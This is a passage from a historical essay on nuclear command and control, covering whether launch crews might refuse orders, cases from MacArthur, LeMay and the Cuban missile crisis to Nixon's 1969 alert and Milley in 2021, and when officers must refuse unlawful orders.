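| One third | 95.5% | 67% |
| 50% | 81% | 50% |
| 70% | 47% | 30% |
| 90% | 8% | 10% |

Nobody knows the real refusal rate. These figures also leave out the airborne command post's vote and a setting, described in an article published by Air Force Global Strike Command, that lets the missiles accept commands by radio if all the crews are compromised. However, one officer's refusal can cancel a crew's vote, so crews would refuse more often than individual officers. If one officer in ten would not turn the key, about 19 per cent of crews would fail to vote.

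The assumption that crews decide independently matters more than any of this. Five crews in one squadron have had the same training, receive the same message and have heard the same news, so they would probably tend to doubt or believe an order together. Suppose that nine orders in ten look reasonable and 5 per cent of crews refuse them, while the tenth looks absurd and 90 per cent refuse. The average refusal rate is 13.5 per cent, and if crews refused independently at that rate, the squadron would launch 99.9 per cent of the time. But because refusals depend on the order, the squadron would launch almost every time on the reasonable orders and only about 8 per cent of the time on the absurd one.

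Crews can also influence each other towards launching. Rosenbaum imagines an officer who knows that most of the others will fire and reasons that refusing would save only a few million people out of tens of millions. In a Minuteman squadron, refusing might save nobody, because two other crews could launch the same missiles. An officer who understands the voting rule therefore has less reason to refuse alone and more reason to find out what the other crews think.

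That is what Bassett did, if Bordne's story is true. Each crew on Okinawa controlled four missiles, so his refusal alone would have held back only four of the 32. To hold back the other 28, he had to call the other launch officers and get them to wait, by persuasion or, in one case, by threat.

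## When were officers readier to use force than their leaders?

People who distrust the military with nuclear weapons usually have senior commanders in mind, not lieutenant colonels at warning centres or submarine captains. They have good reason, since several generals pressed for attacks that presidents refused, and these cases are far better documented than Okinawa or B-59. Aggressive advice like this was common during the Cold War, and leaders could turn it down. Unauthorized action was rarer but more dangerous, because it could leave a leader nothing to decide.

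### MacArthur and Truman

Truman kept atomic bombs from his generals by placing them in the custody of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes how the military pushed hard for custody during the Berlin crisis of 1948, but Truman refused. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the armed forces held no complete bombs.

General Douglas MacArthur commanded the American and allied forces in Korea. In the popular story, he wanted to use the bomb on China and Truman sacked him for it. Forces News quotes the historian Niall Ferguson, who writes that MacArthur proposed dropping up to fifty atomic bombs on Chinese cities.

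The declassified papers give a more mixed picture. According to Dingman's *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (1988), Truman first raised the subject on the evening of 25 June 1950. He asked the Air Force chief, General Hoyt Vandenberg, whether American planes could "take out" Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said that would need atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans for such an attack in case the Soviet Union joined the war. Two weeks later the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set aside their own chairman's suggestion to put atomic weapons at MacArthur's disposal, partly because they doubted his judgement. MacArthur told Vandenberg that month that he saw "a unique use for the atomic bomb" in cutting off Chinese troops if they entered North Korea.

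The Chinese did enter, and by late November they were driving MacArthur's army back. Truman told reporters on 30 November that using the bomb had always been under consideration and that the commander in the field would be in charge of it. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was alarmed and flew to Washington. The generals were calmer, and the Joint Chiefs recommended telling Attlee that the United States did not intend to use the bomb unless it was needed to cover an evacuation or prevent a major disaster. MacArthur had talked about nuclear targets in China with his staff, but he now advised postponing any decision. In late January 1951 he refused even to consider moving nuclear weapons forward to cover a retreat.

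On 24 December 1950 MacArthur sent Washington a list of targets that would have taken 34 atomic bombs, though listing targets is not the same as asking to hit them. His later statements conflict. In a 1954 interview published after his death, he said he had wanted to drop atomic bombs on enemy bases, according to an encyclopedia entry reposted on RallyPoint. In 1960 he disputed Truman's statement that he had advocated using them, and Truman admitted he had no evidence for it.

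Truman dismissed MacArthur over his public statements about the war, not his views on atomic weapons. In March 1951, while Washington was drafting an offer of ceasefire talks, MacArthur publicly warned China that the allies might stop limiting the war to Korea. On 5 April a Republican leader read out a letter in which MacArthur wrote that there was "no substitute for victory". Truman relieved him six days later. In between, Truman ordered nine complete atomic bombs into Air Force custody and sent bombers across the Pacific because he feared a Soviet attack. He told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission that he was not giving permission to drop the bombs.

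According to S-USIH's *Book Review*, Wellerstein concludes that Truman may have been "the most important anti-nuclear president of the twentieth century". The Korean War supports that view, since Truman never ordered the bomb used there, even when his army was retreating. It is weaker evidence that he was holding back his generals, most of whom saw little use for the bomb in Korea. MacArthur was dangerous mainly because he wanted a wider war with China and tried to make policy in public. Such a war might well have forced Truman to consider using the bomb again, in much worse circumstances.

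### Ridgway and Indochina

General Matthew Ridgway, who took over MacArthur's command, is the usual example of a cautious general, but he had not always been cautious about nuclear weapons. He led the ground forces in Korea in January 1951, and the proposal that MacArthur refused to consider that month seems to have come from him, because Dingman's source is an exchange of messages between the two men.

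By 1954 Ridgway was the Army's chief of staff. Vietnamese communist forces had surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favoured an American air strike to save it. Some planners considered using tactical atomic bombs, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Ridgway argued that air power would not win the war and that ground troops would have to follow. The Army estimated that victory would take seven American divisions if the French withdrew and twelve if China intervened, with or without atomic weapons. Only the Air Force chief supported Radford, and he did so with reservations.

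Eisenhower, who was now president, would not intervene without the support of Congress and allies, and Britain refused to join. The garrison surrendered on 7 May. Ridgway later counted his opposition among the things he was proudest of, but Eisenhower's conditions might have kept the United States out anyway. Ridgway did at least show the president that an air strike that looked like a small commitment could lead to a large land war. He had just fought such a war in Asia, and he was arguing against the country's highest-ranking officer.

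### Permission in advance

Eisenhower, a former five-star general, trusted senior commanders with more authority than Truman did, and predelegation began under him. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he allowed air defence forces in late 1956 to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and, in late 1959, instructions to the heads of the Strategic Air Command and the Atlantic and European commands.

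The head of SAC could order an attack on the Soviet Union if a nuclear attack had hit the United States and he could not reach the president. The Joint Chiefs told him, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, that the attack on the United States must "in fact" have occurred and that he must authenticate it through procedures the president had approved. Commanders overseas had to make every effort to consult the president, as far as they could without losing their forces. If they could not reach him, or had to act at once to avoid a catastrophic defeat, they could use nuclear weapons against the forces attacking them, but they could not strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

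These limits had a large gap, because the instructions did not clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad. Burr (2001) points out in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that if Soviet-led armies had overrun the American troops in West Germany with tanks, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself.

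Eisenhower did worry about who would hold the power. In June 1958 he said that delegating it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. That December he insisted that they not pass the authority down without specific presidential approval, even to the general commanding an army in Germany.

In 1959 Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mostly for the Air Force. Admiral Harry Felt, who headed the Pacific Command, let Ellsberg's research team visit every command post in the region and talk to anyone. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) writes that Eisenhower had given Felt authority to use nuclear weapons if communications failed, and that Felt had passed the same authority to officers below him. In those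 years the link between Washington and Hawaii went down about once a day on average, as did the link between Hawaii and the western Pacific.

The best-known case is that of a major at Kunsan, South Korea, who in 1960 had 12 planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. According to The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977), Ellsberg said the major "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg recalls asking the major what the pilots would do if he sent them up on his own decision and they received no further order. The major thought most of them would come back, but that if one went on to his target, the others might as well follow.

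The declassified papers bear out much of this. Ellsberg publicly described Eisenhower's predelegation in 1977, two decades before the government released the documents, though he dates it to 1958, a little earlier than they do. The evidence for what Felt did and what the major believed comes mainly from Ellsberg. If he was right, the major did not have presidential authority in any sense Eisenhower intended. A permission meant for a handful of commanders had become a widespread belief about what an officer could do when the telephone line failed, which bad weather could have caused.

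In January 1961 Ellsberg briefed McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who warned Kennedy that month that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy did not change the instructions, so they were in force during the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said he feared that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and argued that only the president should decide. In March 1964 he recommended that President Lyndon Johnson renew the instructions, and Johnson did. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election, talked about predelegation, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy urged him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record, according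 to the National Security Archive.

The instructions had another flaw that lasted until 1968. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes a meeting on 14 October that year about the orders, by then codenamed Furtherance. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. Johnson's advisers wanted to allow a limited response against the responsible country and to have commanders answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. His national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him the old plan "was dangerous." All the Joint Chiefs agreed to the change, and Johnson approved it the next day.

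Presidents gave officers these powers, kept them secret and renewed them despite warnings, and no commander is known to have used them. Felt's decision to share them counts most against senior commanders. In 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that elements of predelegation still existed.

### LeMay and Power

The head of SAC was the most important holder of this authority. General Curtis LeMay held the post until 1957, followed by General Thomas Power until 1964.

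LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, treated the war plan as his own. Ellsberg told Democracy Now! that the Joint Chiefs could hardly get the target lists from him. Robert Sprague, who helped lead a government study of American defences in 1957, recalled LeMay telling him that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay answered that it was his policy. Taken literally, this means LeMay planned to start a nuclear war on his own judgement of a warning, though Sprague told the story long afterwards and LeMay may have been showing off to a visitor.

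In December 1950, when his bombers were expecting orders to cross the Pacific, LeMay opposed using nuclear weapons in Korea. He may simply have wanted to save a small stockpile for use against the Soviet Union.

A president had also approved the generals' plan for general war, which would have killed hundreds of millions of people. In the spring of 1961 the White House asked the Joint Chiefs how many people the plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. Ellsberg, who drafted the question, expected them to have no answer, but they promptly sent back a graph that rose from 275 million deaths to 325 million after six months. Deaths in eastern Europe and in neighbouring countries reached by fallout brought the total to roughly 600 million. Ellsberg stresses that Eisenhower had approved the plan, including its attacks on cities however the war began, and had ordered the planning for a first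 strike. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, was one of the few senior officers known to have objected. He thought it "unfair" to attack China if it had done nothing.

William Kaufmann, another RAND analyst, briefed Power on a plan that would spare Soviet cities at the start of a war. Power asked why anyone wanted to save Russian lives, and said that if two Americans and one Russian were left at the end, the United States had won. Horace Wade, an Air Force general who served under Power, later said he used to worry that Power was unstable yet controlled so many weapons.

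On 24 October 1962, as SAC went to DEFCON 2 during the missile crisis, General Power broadcast a message to his forces unencoded so the Soviets could hear it. He had orders to raise the alert but not to advertise it. Two days later, SAC's test range in California fired an intercontinental missile in a routine test that nobody had thought to cancel. Power's broadcast could have convinced the Soviet leadership that an attack was coming. The alert seems to have had the effect he wanted, since Plokhy, writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine, credits it with softening Khrushchev's position. That outcome doesn't make it a good decision for a general to take alone. But Power was sending a signal, and he used none of the launch authority he held that week.

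### The Joint Chiefs and Kennedy

On 19 October, five days before Power's broadcast, the Joint Chiefs met Kennedy to discuss the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy secretly taped the meeting. The transcript, in *The Presidential Recordings*, edited by Naftali and Zelikow (2001), is the best single record of generals pressing a president to use force.

Before meeting Kennedy, the Chiefs had agreed to recommend a massive air strike on Cuban military targets without warning. They disagreed about an invasion, which their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, resisted. Kennedy opened the meeting by explaining why he hesitated. He thought that if the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviets would probably take West Berlin, which American troops could not defend with conventional weapons. His only alternative would then be "to fire nuclear weapons". He also thought the allies would blame the United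 States for losing Berlin over an island that did not matter to them.

LeMay, by then head of the Air Force, disagreed with almost every step. He said the Soviets would not retaliate if Kennedy told them that the United States would fight for Berlin. He argued that a blockade would give them time to hide the missiles, and that the United States would drift into a war on worse terms. "This is almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich," he told the president, whose father had been ambassador in London in 1938 and supported appeasement. Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, saw only a military solution. General Earle Wheeler of the Army said that combining a surprise air strike, a blockade and an invasion was the "lowest-risk course of action".

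Kennedy did not believe them. He told them the Soviets could not let the United States destroy their missiles and "kill a lot of Russians and not do anything". Taylor also expected a Soviet response, but a smaller one. When LeMay remarked that Kennedy was in a pretty bad fix, Kennedy replied that LeMay was in it with him.

Shoup was the exception among the chiefs. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had long had far more missiles aimed at the United States from its own territory, and nobody had proposed attacking it for that. He asked why Cuba, "that little pipsqueak of a place", would attack on its own. But he too told Kennedy that getting rid of the threat would take a full-scale effort.

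The Chiefs had sensible arguments. Kennedy himself said that doing nothing would leave him facing the same crisis over Berlin in a few months, with more missiles in Cuba. Civilians were divided too, and Taylor told him that the arguments among the Chiefs had closely followed those among his other advisers. The Chiefs were advising a conventional attack, not a nuclear one, but they badly underestimated the risk. Soviet nuclear warheads had reached Cuba on 4 October, and American intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Crisis Lasted 59 Days, Not Just 13* (2022). About 100 of them were for short-range weapons that the Soviets could have used against an invading army. Kennedy did not know this either, but he made the safer assumption that the Soviets would hit back somewhere.

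History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)* says Kennedy called the meeting to announce his decision for a blockade, not to consult. The record suggests the question was more open. At the next day's National Security Council, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), McNamara argued that a blockade would avoid a sudden move that might escalate to general war, while Taylor reported that the Chiefs still favoured an air strike. On 21 October Kennedy went over the strike plan again with Taylor and General Walter Sweeney, who would have run it. Sweeney was sure the strike would succeed but admitted it would probably not destroy every known missile. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, Taylor reported Kennedy's view that if they made the strike, they would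 "do the whole job".

An officer's honest estimate weakened the case for the attack that most of the officers wanted. Kennedy chose the blockade, but the Chiefs were still urging an invasion on 27 October. That day he told his advisers that the bloodshed would be hard to justify if the United States could have removed the missiles from Cuba by giving up its own in Turkey.

### The U-2 over Cuba

That same Saturday, hours before B-59 surfaced, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Plokhy reconstructs the decision from the officers' recollections.

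General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba, expected an American attack at any hour. On the evening of 26 October he told Moscow that he would use his anti-aircraft weapons if the Americans struck his positions. The night passed quietly, and around eight in the morning he ordered his troops to fire only if the enemy attacked them directly. An hour later, radar picked up Anderson's plane. It spent more than an hour over the island photographing missile sites, while regimental commanders kept asking for permission to shoot.

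Pliyev had kidney disease and had gone to rest after a sleepless night. His deputy for air defence, General Stepan Grechko, was the duty officer at headquarters. Another deputy, General Leonid Garbuz, joined him at about ten. Both knew that Pliyev had forbidden firing without his direct order, and they could not reach him. Grechko worried that the photographs would be in Washington within hours. When the radar operator said that the plane would be gone in five minutes, Grechko decided to shoot it down. "I guess we'll both answer for it," he told Garbuz, who agreed.

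At the missile site near Banes, the battalion commander ordered a salvo of three missiles. A lieutenant, Aleksei Riapenko, fired the first and then the second, which brought the plane down. The men at the site were obeying an order and could not have known that the generals lacked the authority to give it. If any of them had doubted the order, the plane would probably have escaped.

Khrushchev had not wanted this. The defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, sent him a short written report on the morning of 28 October, more than 16 hours after the event. The report did not name anyone or mention that the troops had broken their orders. Malinovsky told Pliyev only that he had been "too hasty". In another telegram that evening, Malinovsky (1962) forbade Pliyev to send up fighters against American reconnaissance planes, in addition to an order not to use the anti-aircraft missiles.

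Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troianovsky recalled that news of the shootdown seriously alarmed Khrushchev, because with nerves so strained a single spark could cause an explosion. That day Khrushchev convened the party leadership and won its agreement to dismantle the missiles. Plokhy considers the shootdown a key factor in the decision. It very likely added urgency, but Khrushchev had been retreating for days. He had turned ships back and offered terms, and Kennedy had now privately promised to remove the American missiles from Turkey. A letter from Fidel Castro had also frightened him. The shootdown showed him that his own generals could make him lose control of events.

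The attack also put Kennedy under pressure. His advisers took it for a deliberate escalation by Moscow, since they could not know that two deputies in a bunker near Havana had made the decision. Kennedy chose not to retaliate. If he had ordered an attack on the missile site that afternoon, as his military plans allowed, Grechko's decision could have started a war that neither leader wanted.

### Pliyev's nuclear weapons

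The same command in Cuba had tactical nuclear warheads for Luna rockets and cruise missiles, and nuclear bombs for aircraft. Pliyev's authority from Moscow to use them changed during 1962. According to *Warsaw Pact*, a study of Soviet nuclear command, he was at first allowed to use tactical missiles against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow and had no other means of defence left. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped to plan the deployment, said that Khrushchev gave this permission orally.

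| Date in 1962 | What Moscow did | What Pliyev could do |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Gave conditional permission, apparently by word of mouth | Use tactical missiles against an invasion if cut off from Moscow and otherwise unable to defend himself |
| 8 September | Drafted the same permission in writing, which Malinovsky declined to sign | Nothing on his own written authority |
| 22 and 25 October | Sent cables forbidding any nuclear use without explicit authorization | Nothing without Moscow |
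| 27 October | Repeated the ban for missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas and aircraft | Nothing without Moscow |
| About 5 November | Left the tactical warheads in Cuba under his command | Keep them |
| 20 November | Ordered home 6 bombs, 12 Luna warheads and 80 cruise missile warheads | Ship them |

Moscow therefore withdrew the looser permission before the most dangerous days. The warheads were also stored away from the missiles, and Pliyev could not release them on his own authority. On paper, these controls were tighter than the American ones, under which Eisenhower's instructions still applied.

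The U-2 shootdown makes the written orders less reassuring. *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (Malinovsky, 1962) "categorically" confirmed the nuclear ban at 16.30 on 27 October. Malinovsky reported that the plane was shot down at 18.20 Moscow time. If the telegram also used Moscow time, as seems likely, Pliyev's deputies broke one standing order less than two hours after Moscow had repeated another. Firing a nuclear weapon would have taken many more people and much more time than firing an anti-aircraft missile, and nobody has found evidence that either general considered it. But an invasion would have cut the telephone lines, and the ban would then have depended on the same exhausted men.

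Using the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba would also have depended on Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads. He later wrote that using them would have been "the beginning of the end" and that "only madmen could unleash a nuclear war". His words deserve weight because he had the weapons in his care and understood what they would do, but he wrote them afterwards and had never received an order to hand the warheads over. The plan for defending Cuba included those warheads, and it was his job to supply them.

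### Flight 007

The clearest case of officers using force by mistake came on 1 September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner was flying from Alaska to Seoul and had drifted hundreds of kilometres off course, probably because the crew had left the autopilot on a fixed heading. It had already crossed the Kamchatka peninsula, where Soviet fighters failed to catch it. An American reconnaissance plane had been flying off Kamchatka that night, and the Soviet air defence forces took the airliner for a spy plane.

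After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia released recordings of the controllers, and investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization used them to follow the argument on the ground. General Valery Kamensky said they should find out whether the plane was civilian. General Anatoly Kornukov, who commanded an air base on Sakhalin, answered that no civilian plane would have flown over Kamchatka without identifying itself, and pressed for an attack. The investigators concluded that the Soviets had not made every effort to identify the plane.

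The fighter pilot, Gennady Osipovich, told the controllers that the plane's lights were flashing. He fired his cannon as a warning, but he had no tracer shells, so the airline crew probably saw nothing. Then he fired two missiles. In interviews in the 1990s he said that he had seen two rows of windows and known it was a civilian type of aircraft. He did not tell the controllers, and they did not ask. He thought a civilian plane could easily be adapted for spying.

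The Soviet officers were under pressure from above and short of time. In April American naval aircraft had flown over one of the Kuril Islands, which the Soviets held, and Osipovich remembered a commission reprimanding his regiment for failing to stop them. No published record shows a political leader ordering the attack on the airliner, though the leadership had set the rules for protecting the border and later defended the shootdown.

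Less than four weeks after Osipovich shot down the Korean airliner, Petrov decided that the five missiles reported by his warning system were not real. His job was to report, and he could correct himself if the radars found something. Osipovich's controllers thought they had minutes before an intruder escaped for the second time that night. Grechko had been in the same position in Cuba, where a plane was about to leave with photographs. Both times, the officers seem to have worried more about explaining why they had let the plane go than about what would happen if they shot it down.

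## When were leaders the greater danger?

On 26 October 1962, the day before Soviet officers shot down the U-2 over Cuba, the Cuban leader Fidel Castro warned Khrushchev to expect an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. He thought an air strike on selected targets was most likely. But if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever", however terrible the solution. Khrushchev replied on 30 October that Castro had proposed a nuclear first strike, which would have been "the start of a thermonuclear world war". He considered this wrong and wrote that Cuba would have been the first to burn. *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) includes both letters.

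Castro's proposal applied only if Cuba was invaded, which he thought was the less likely kind of attack. The English version of the Russian copy, Castro (1962), in *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev*, is also milder, with an attack making the moment right "for considering the elimination of such a danger". Khrushchev presumably read the Russian, and he still took it as a call to strike first. That seems a fair reading, since Castro wanted the Soviet Union to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons before the Americans could use theirs.

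The letter may have helped to end the crisis. The Center for Free Cuba's *OTD Castro sends letter to Khrushchev requesting nuclear first strike on USA* (2022) quotes Michelle Paranzino of the US Naval War College, who says that the letter alarmed Khrushchev and spurred him to settle. Castro had no authority over the Soviet warheads on the island, and Khrushchev, who turned him down, was also a political leader.

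Castro commanded Cuba's own anti-aircraft guns. He told Khrushchev that he had mobilized 50 batteries on 24 October and that the crews had to be given orders to shoot. Khrushchev also wrongly blamed him for shooting down the U-2. Castro then agreed to hold fire while the negotiations lasted. By 30 October, Khrushchev was calling the shootdown "in the end a useful act", because it had ended without complications.

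### The alert that nobody explained

President Richard Nixon could use US nuclear forces as a threat. In 1969 he and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted North Vietnam to make concessions at the Paris peace talks. Nixon believed in what he called the madman theory, that opponents would back down if they thought he might do something crazy. In July he warned Hanoi that he would take "measures of great consequence and force" if the talks had produced nothing by 1 November.

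Kissinger's staff were meanwhile planning to bomb and mine North Vietnam. A September paper included a "clean nuclear interdiction" of three mountain passes into Laos and nuclear attacks on two railway lines to China. Burr and Kimball (2015), who have published many of the documents, think this may be the only time Nixon's White House put nuclear options in writing. Nixon dropped the planned offensive in October, partly because antiwar protests were due, and ordered a secret nuclear alert instead.

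The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. General Earle Wheeler, who had urged Kennedy to attack Cuba in 1962 and now chaired the Joint Chiefs, had to choose moves that the Soviets would notice but not find threatening. Bombers went on higher ground alert, more missile submarines put to sea, and a destroyer shadowed a Soviet merchant ship heading for North Vietnam. In the last four days, B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons circled over eastern Alaska. Scott Sagan reported that one came dangerously close to an accident, according to Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016).

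The commanders who ran the alert did not know what it was for. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) describes how the Pentagon could not or would not tell them, and how officers at the Strategic Air Command could only guess that it concerned Vietnam. On 6 November, after the alert ended, Wheeler complained to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird that nobody could measure its success because "the objectives of the test are unknown".

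Wheeler's complaint came a week after the bombers had landed. In the published documents, no commander refuses or insists on hearing the purpose first. Several made the alert bigger. Wheeler had asked them for ideas, and in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1969) he sent Laird their recommendations for making the signals more intense. Commanders did show some caution about details. Admiral John McCain, who headed the Pacific Command, advised against extra reconnaissance flights near the Soviet Union because of the risk to the aircraft.

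Laird, a civilian and a former congressman, resisted most. According to Sagan, he first tried to ignore the order, offering excuses about exercises and readiness in the hope that Nixon would forget it. He had good reason to want a delay, because a worldwide exercise called High Heels, in which commanders practised sending nuclear orders, was due at the same time. An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that if the Soviets picked up a threatening practice message while watching real forces prepare, it "could cause a hazardous situation". Kissinger refused to postpone the alert, so Laird cut the exercise down to officials in Washington. Later in the month, his staff were still asking whether the risks were manageable, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

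Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, concluded that Nixon's nuclear alert was both ineffective and dangerous, "the worst of all worlds". The CIA saw no sign of acute concern in Moscow. Sagan and Suri also found that officials and officers fought some of Nixon's orders, ignored others, and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked when it suited their own organizations. They described the alert as only "loosely coupled" to his orders. Such disobedience is a weak safeguard because it can add risk as easily as remove it.

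The purpose of the 1969 alert remains in dispute. Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation. They gave two possible purposes, to apply pressure over Vietnam and to warn the Soviet Union not to attack China's nuclear sites. The Vietnam explanation looks stronger. Kissinger asked for a show of readiness "on or about 1 November", the date Nixon had given Hanoi, and Nixon's chief of staff wrote in his diary that Kissinger wanted to "jar" the Soviets and the North Vietnamese.

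In 1969 a president took a nuclear risk to improve his bargaining position, and the person who did most to restrain him was a civilian. In February, officers on the Joint Staff had themselves suggested an actual or pretended "technical escalation", a term that covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Laird passed the idea on but made clear he did not support it, and Kissinger asked for something less risky.

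### Schlesinger's instruction

By the summer of 1974 Nixon was facing impeachment over Watergate and drinking heavily. He told visiting members of Congress that he could go into his office, pick up the telephone, and in 25 minutes millions of people would be dead. Nichols, in *The President's Weapon*, thinks Nixon was probably trying to convey the burden of the job rather than making a threat. Senator Alan Cranston was worried enough to warn Defense Secretary James Schlesinger about "a berserk President". Major Hering had asked his question about the president's judgement in 1973.

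In the usual story, Schlesinger told the military to check any unusual order from the White House with him or Kissinger before carrying it out. A version of this story became public within weeks of Nixon's resignation on 9 August. According to Time, a front-page New York Times report of 25 August quoted a senior Pentagon official as saying Schlesinger had worried that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly and use them to block the constitutional process. The official called the concern hypothetical. Schlesinger said he had been careful not to interfere with the proper chain of command.

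Stanley Kutler, a historian of Watergate, rejected the story in History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*. As far as he could determine, it all came from Schlesinger, and he had found no document that supported it and no other official who would confirm it. The messages commanders received that week were either routine or vague, and retired generals he interviewed in the 1980s were insulted by the suggestion that they had needed such instructions. General Bruce Palmer told him that "civilian supremacy was bred into me".

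Others believe Schlesinger. The historian Gil Troy, in The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?*, asks who would write down such an order, and thinks Schlesinger more likely to have risked his career than to have invented the story. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, treats it as fact that Schlesinger kept Nixon from giving the military improper orders. More recently, Axios' *First look* (2022) reported that Garrett Graff's book on Watergate quotes a front-line officer who received the instruction and called it blunt. The officer asked to remain anonymous because the subject was classified.

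Schlesinger probably did say something to the Joint Chiefs. It is much less certain whether it covered nuclear orders or how far down the chain of command it went, because the evidence for that part is an anonymous officer's account and Schlesinger's later reputation. Troy is right that a careful man would have left no written record, but there would also be no record if the story were false.

The instruction would also have been hard to follow, since a launch order did not need to go through the defense secretary. If Nixon had ordered a launch through the Pentagon's war room, the duty officer would have had to choose between the president's verified order and Schlesinger's private request. Schlesinger was a civilian, and so was Kissinger, the other person he wanted officers to call. Kissinger was an odd choice as a check on Nixon, since he had insisted on the 1969 alert over Laird's objections.

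### Milley and Trump

On 8 January 2021, two days after President Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, telephoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask what would stop an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley then stepped in by going over the launch procedures with the senior officers in the Pentagon's war room.

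What he said there is disputed. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, whose book *Peril* broke the story that September, wrote that Milley told the officers to do nothing without involving him. The Japan Times (2021), also citing the book, reports that Milley knew he was "pulling a Schlesinger". Republicans accused him of insubordination and treason. Milley told the Senate Armed Services Committee later that month that he had only refreshed his staff on the procedures. He said he had told Pelosi that the president alone could order a launch and that he himself was not qualified to judge the president's mental health.

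The evidence is better than for 1974, because Milley has confirmed under oath that the meeting took place, and only its meaning is unclear. The chairman does not command nuclear forces, but the procedures expect him to be on the call as an adviser. If he asked the officers to make sure they called him, he was insisting on a consultation that was already supposed to happen. If he told them to wait for his agreement, he was claiming a veto that the law does not give him. Nothing published suggests that Trump was considering a nuclear strike, so the officers' understanding of the request was never tested.

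In each of these American cases, the person restraining the leader worked around the rules by stalling, giving a private instruction or asking for a telephone call. The law lets an officer openly stop a president only by refusing an unlawful order.

### What the law asks of an officer

American officers must refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful. The modern rule is associated with the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. The case against Lieutenant William Calley established that a soldier cannot plead that he was following orders if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known they were illegal. *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) lists the examples officers learn: firing on noncombatants, giving no quarter, and deliberately cutting off civilians' food or water.

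The duty to disobey applies only to manifestly unlawful orders. Military law presumes that an order is lawful, and anyone who disobeys risks a court martial finding that it was. An order that is merely reckless, or whose legality is debatable, is not manifestly unlawful.

Few nuclear orders would clearly fail this test. The United States does not regard nuclear weapons as illegal in themselves, so a strike's legality depends on whether it is necessary, aims at military targets and avoids disproportionate harm to civilians. If warheads are already on their way, a president who orders retaliation is acting in self-defence, and few officers would call that unlawful. Refusal is more plausible when a president orders a first strike for no good reason. But planners prepare the standard options in advance and military lawyers review them, so the officer would be looking at an approved plan. The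 order would be illegal because of the circumstances, which launch crews cannot judge from the message they receive. Only someone on the line with the president might recognize an unlawful nuclear order in time.

On 14 November 2017, amid alarm over Trump's threats to North Korea, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's nuclear authority. General Robert Kehler, who had headed Strategic Command until 2013, testified that the military does not follow orders blindly and would apply the usual legal tests to a nuclear order. If an order failed them, he said, he would reply that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

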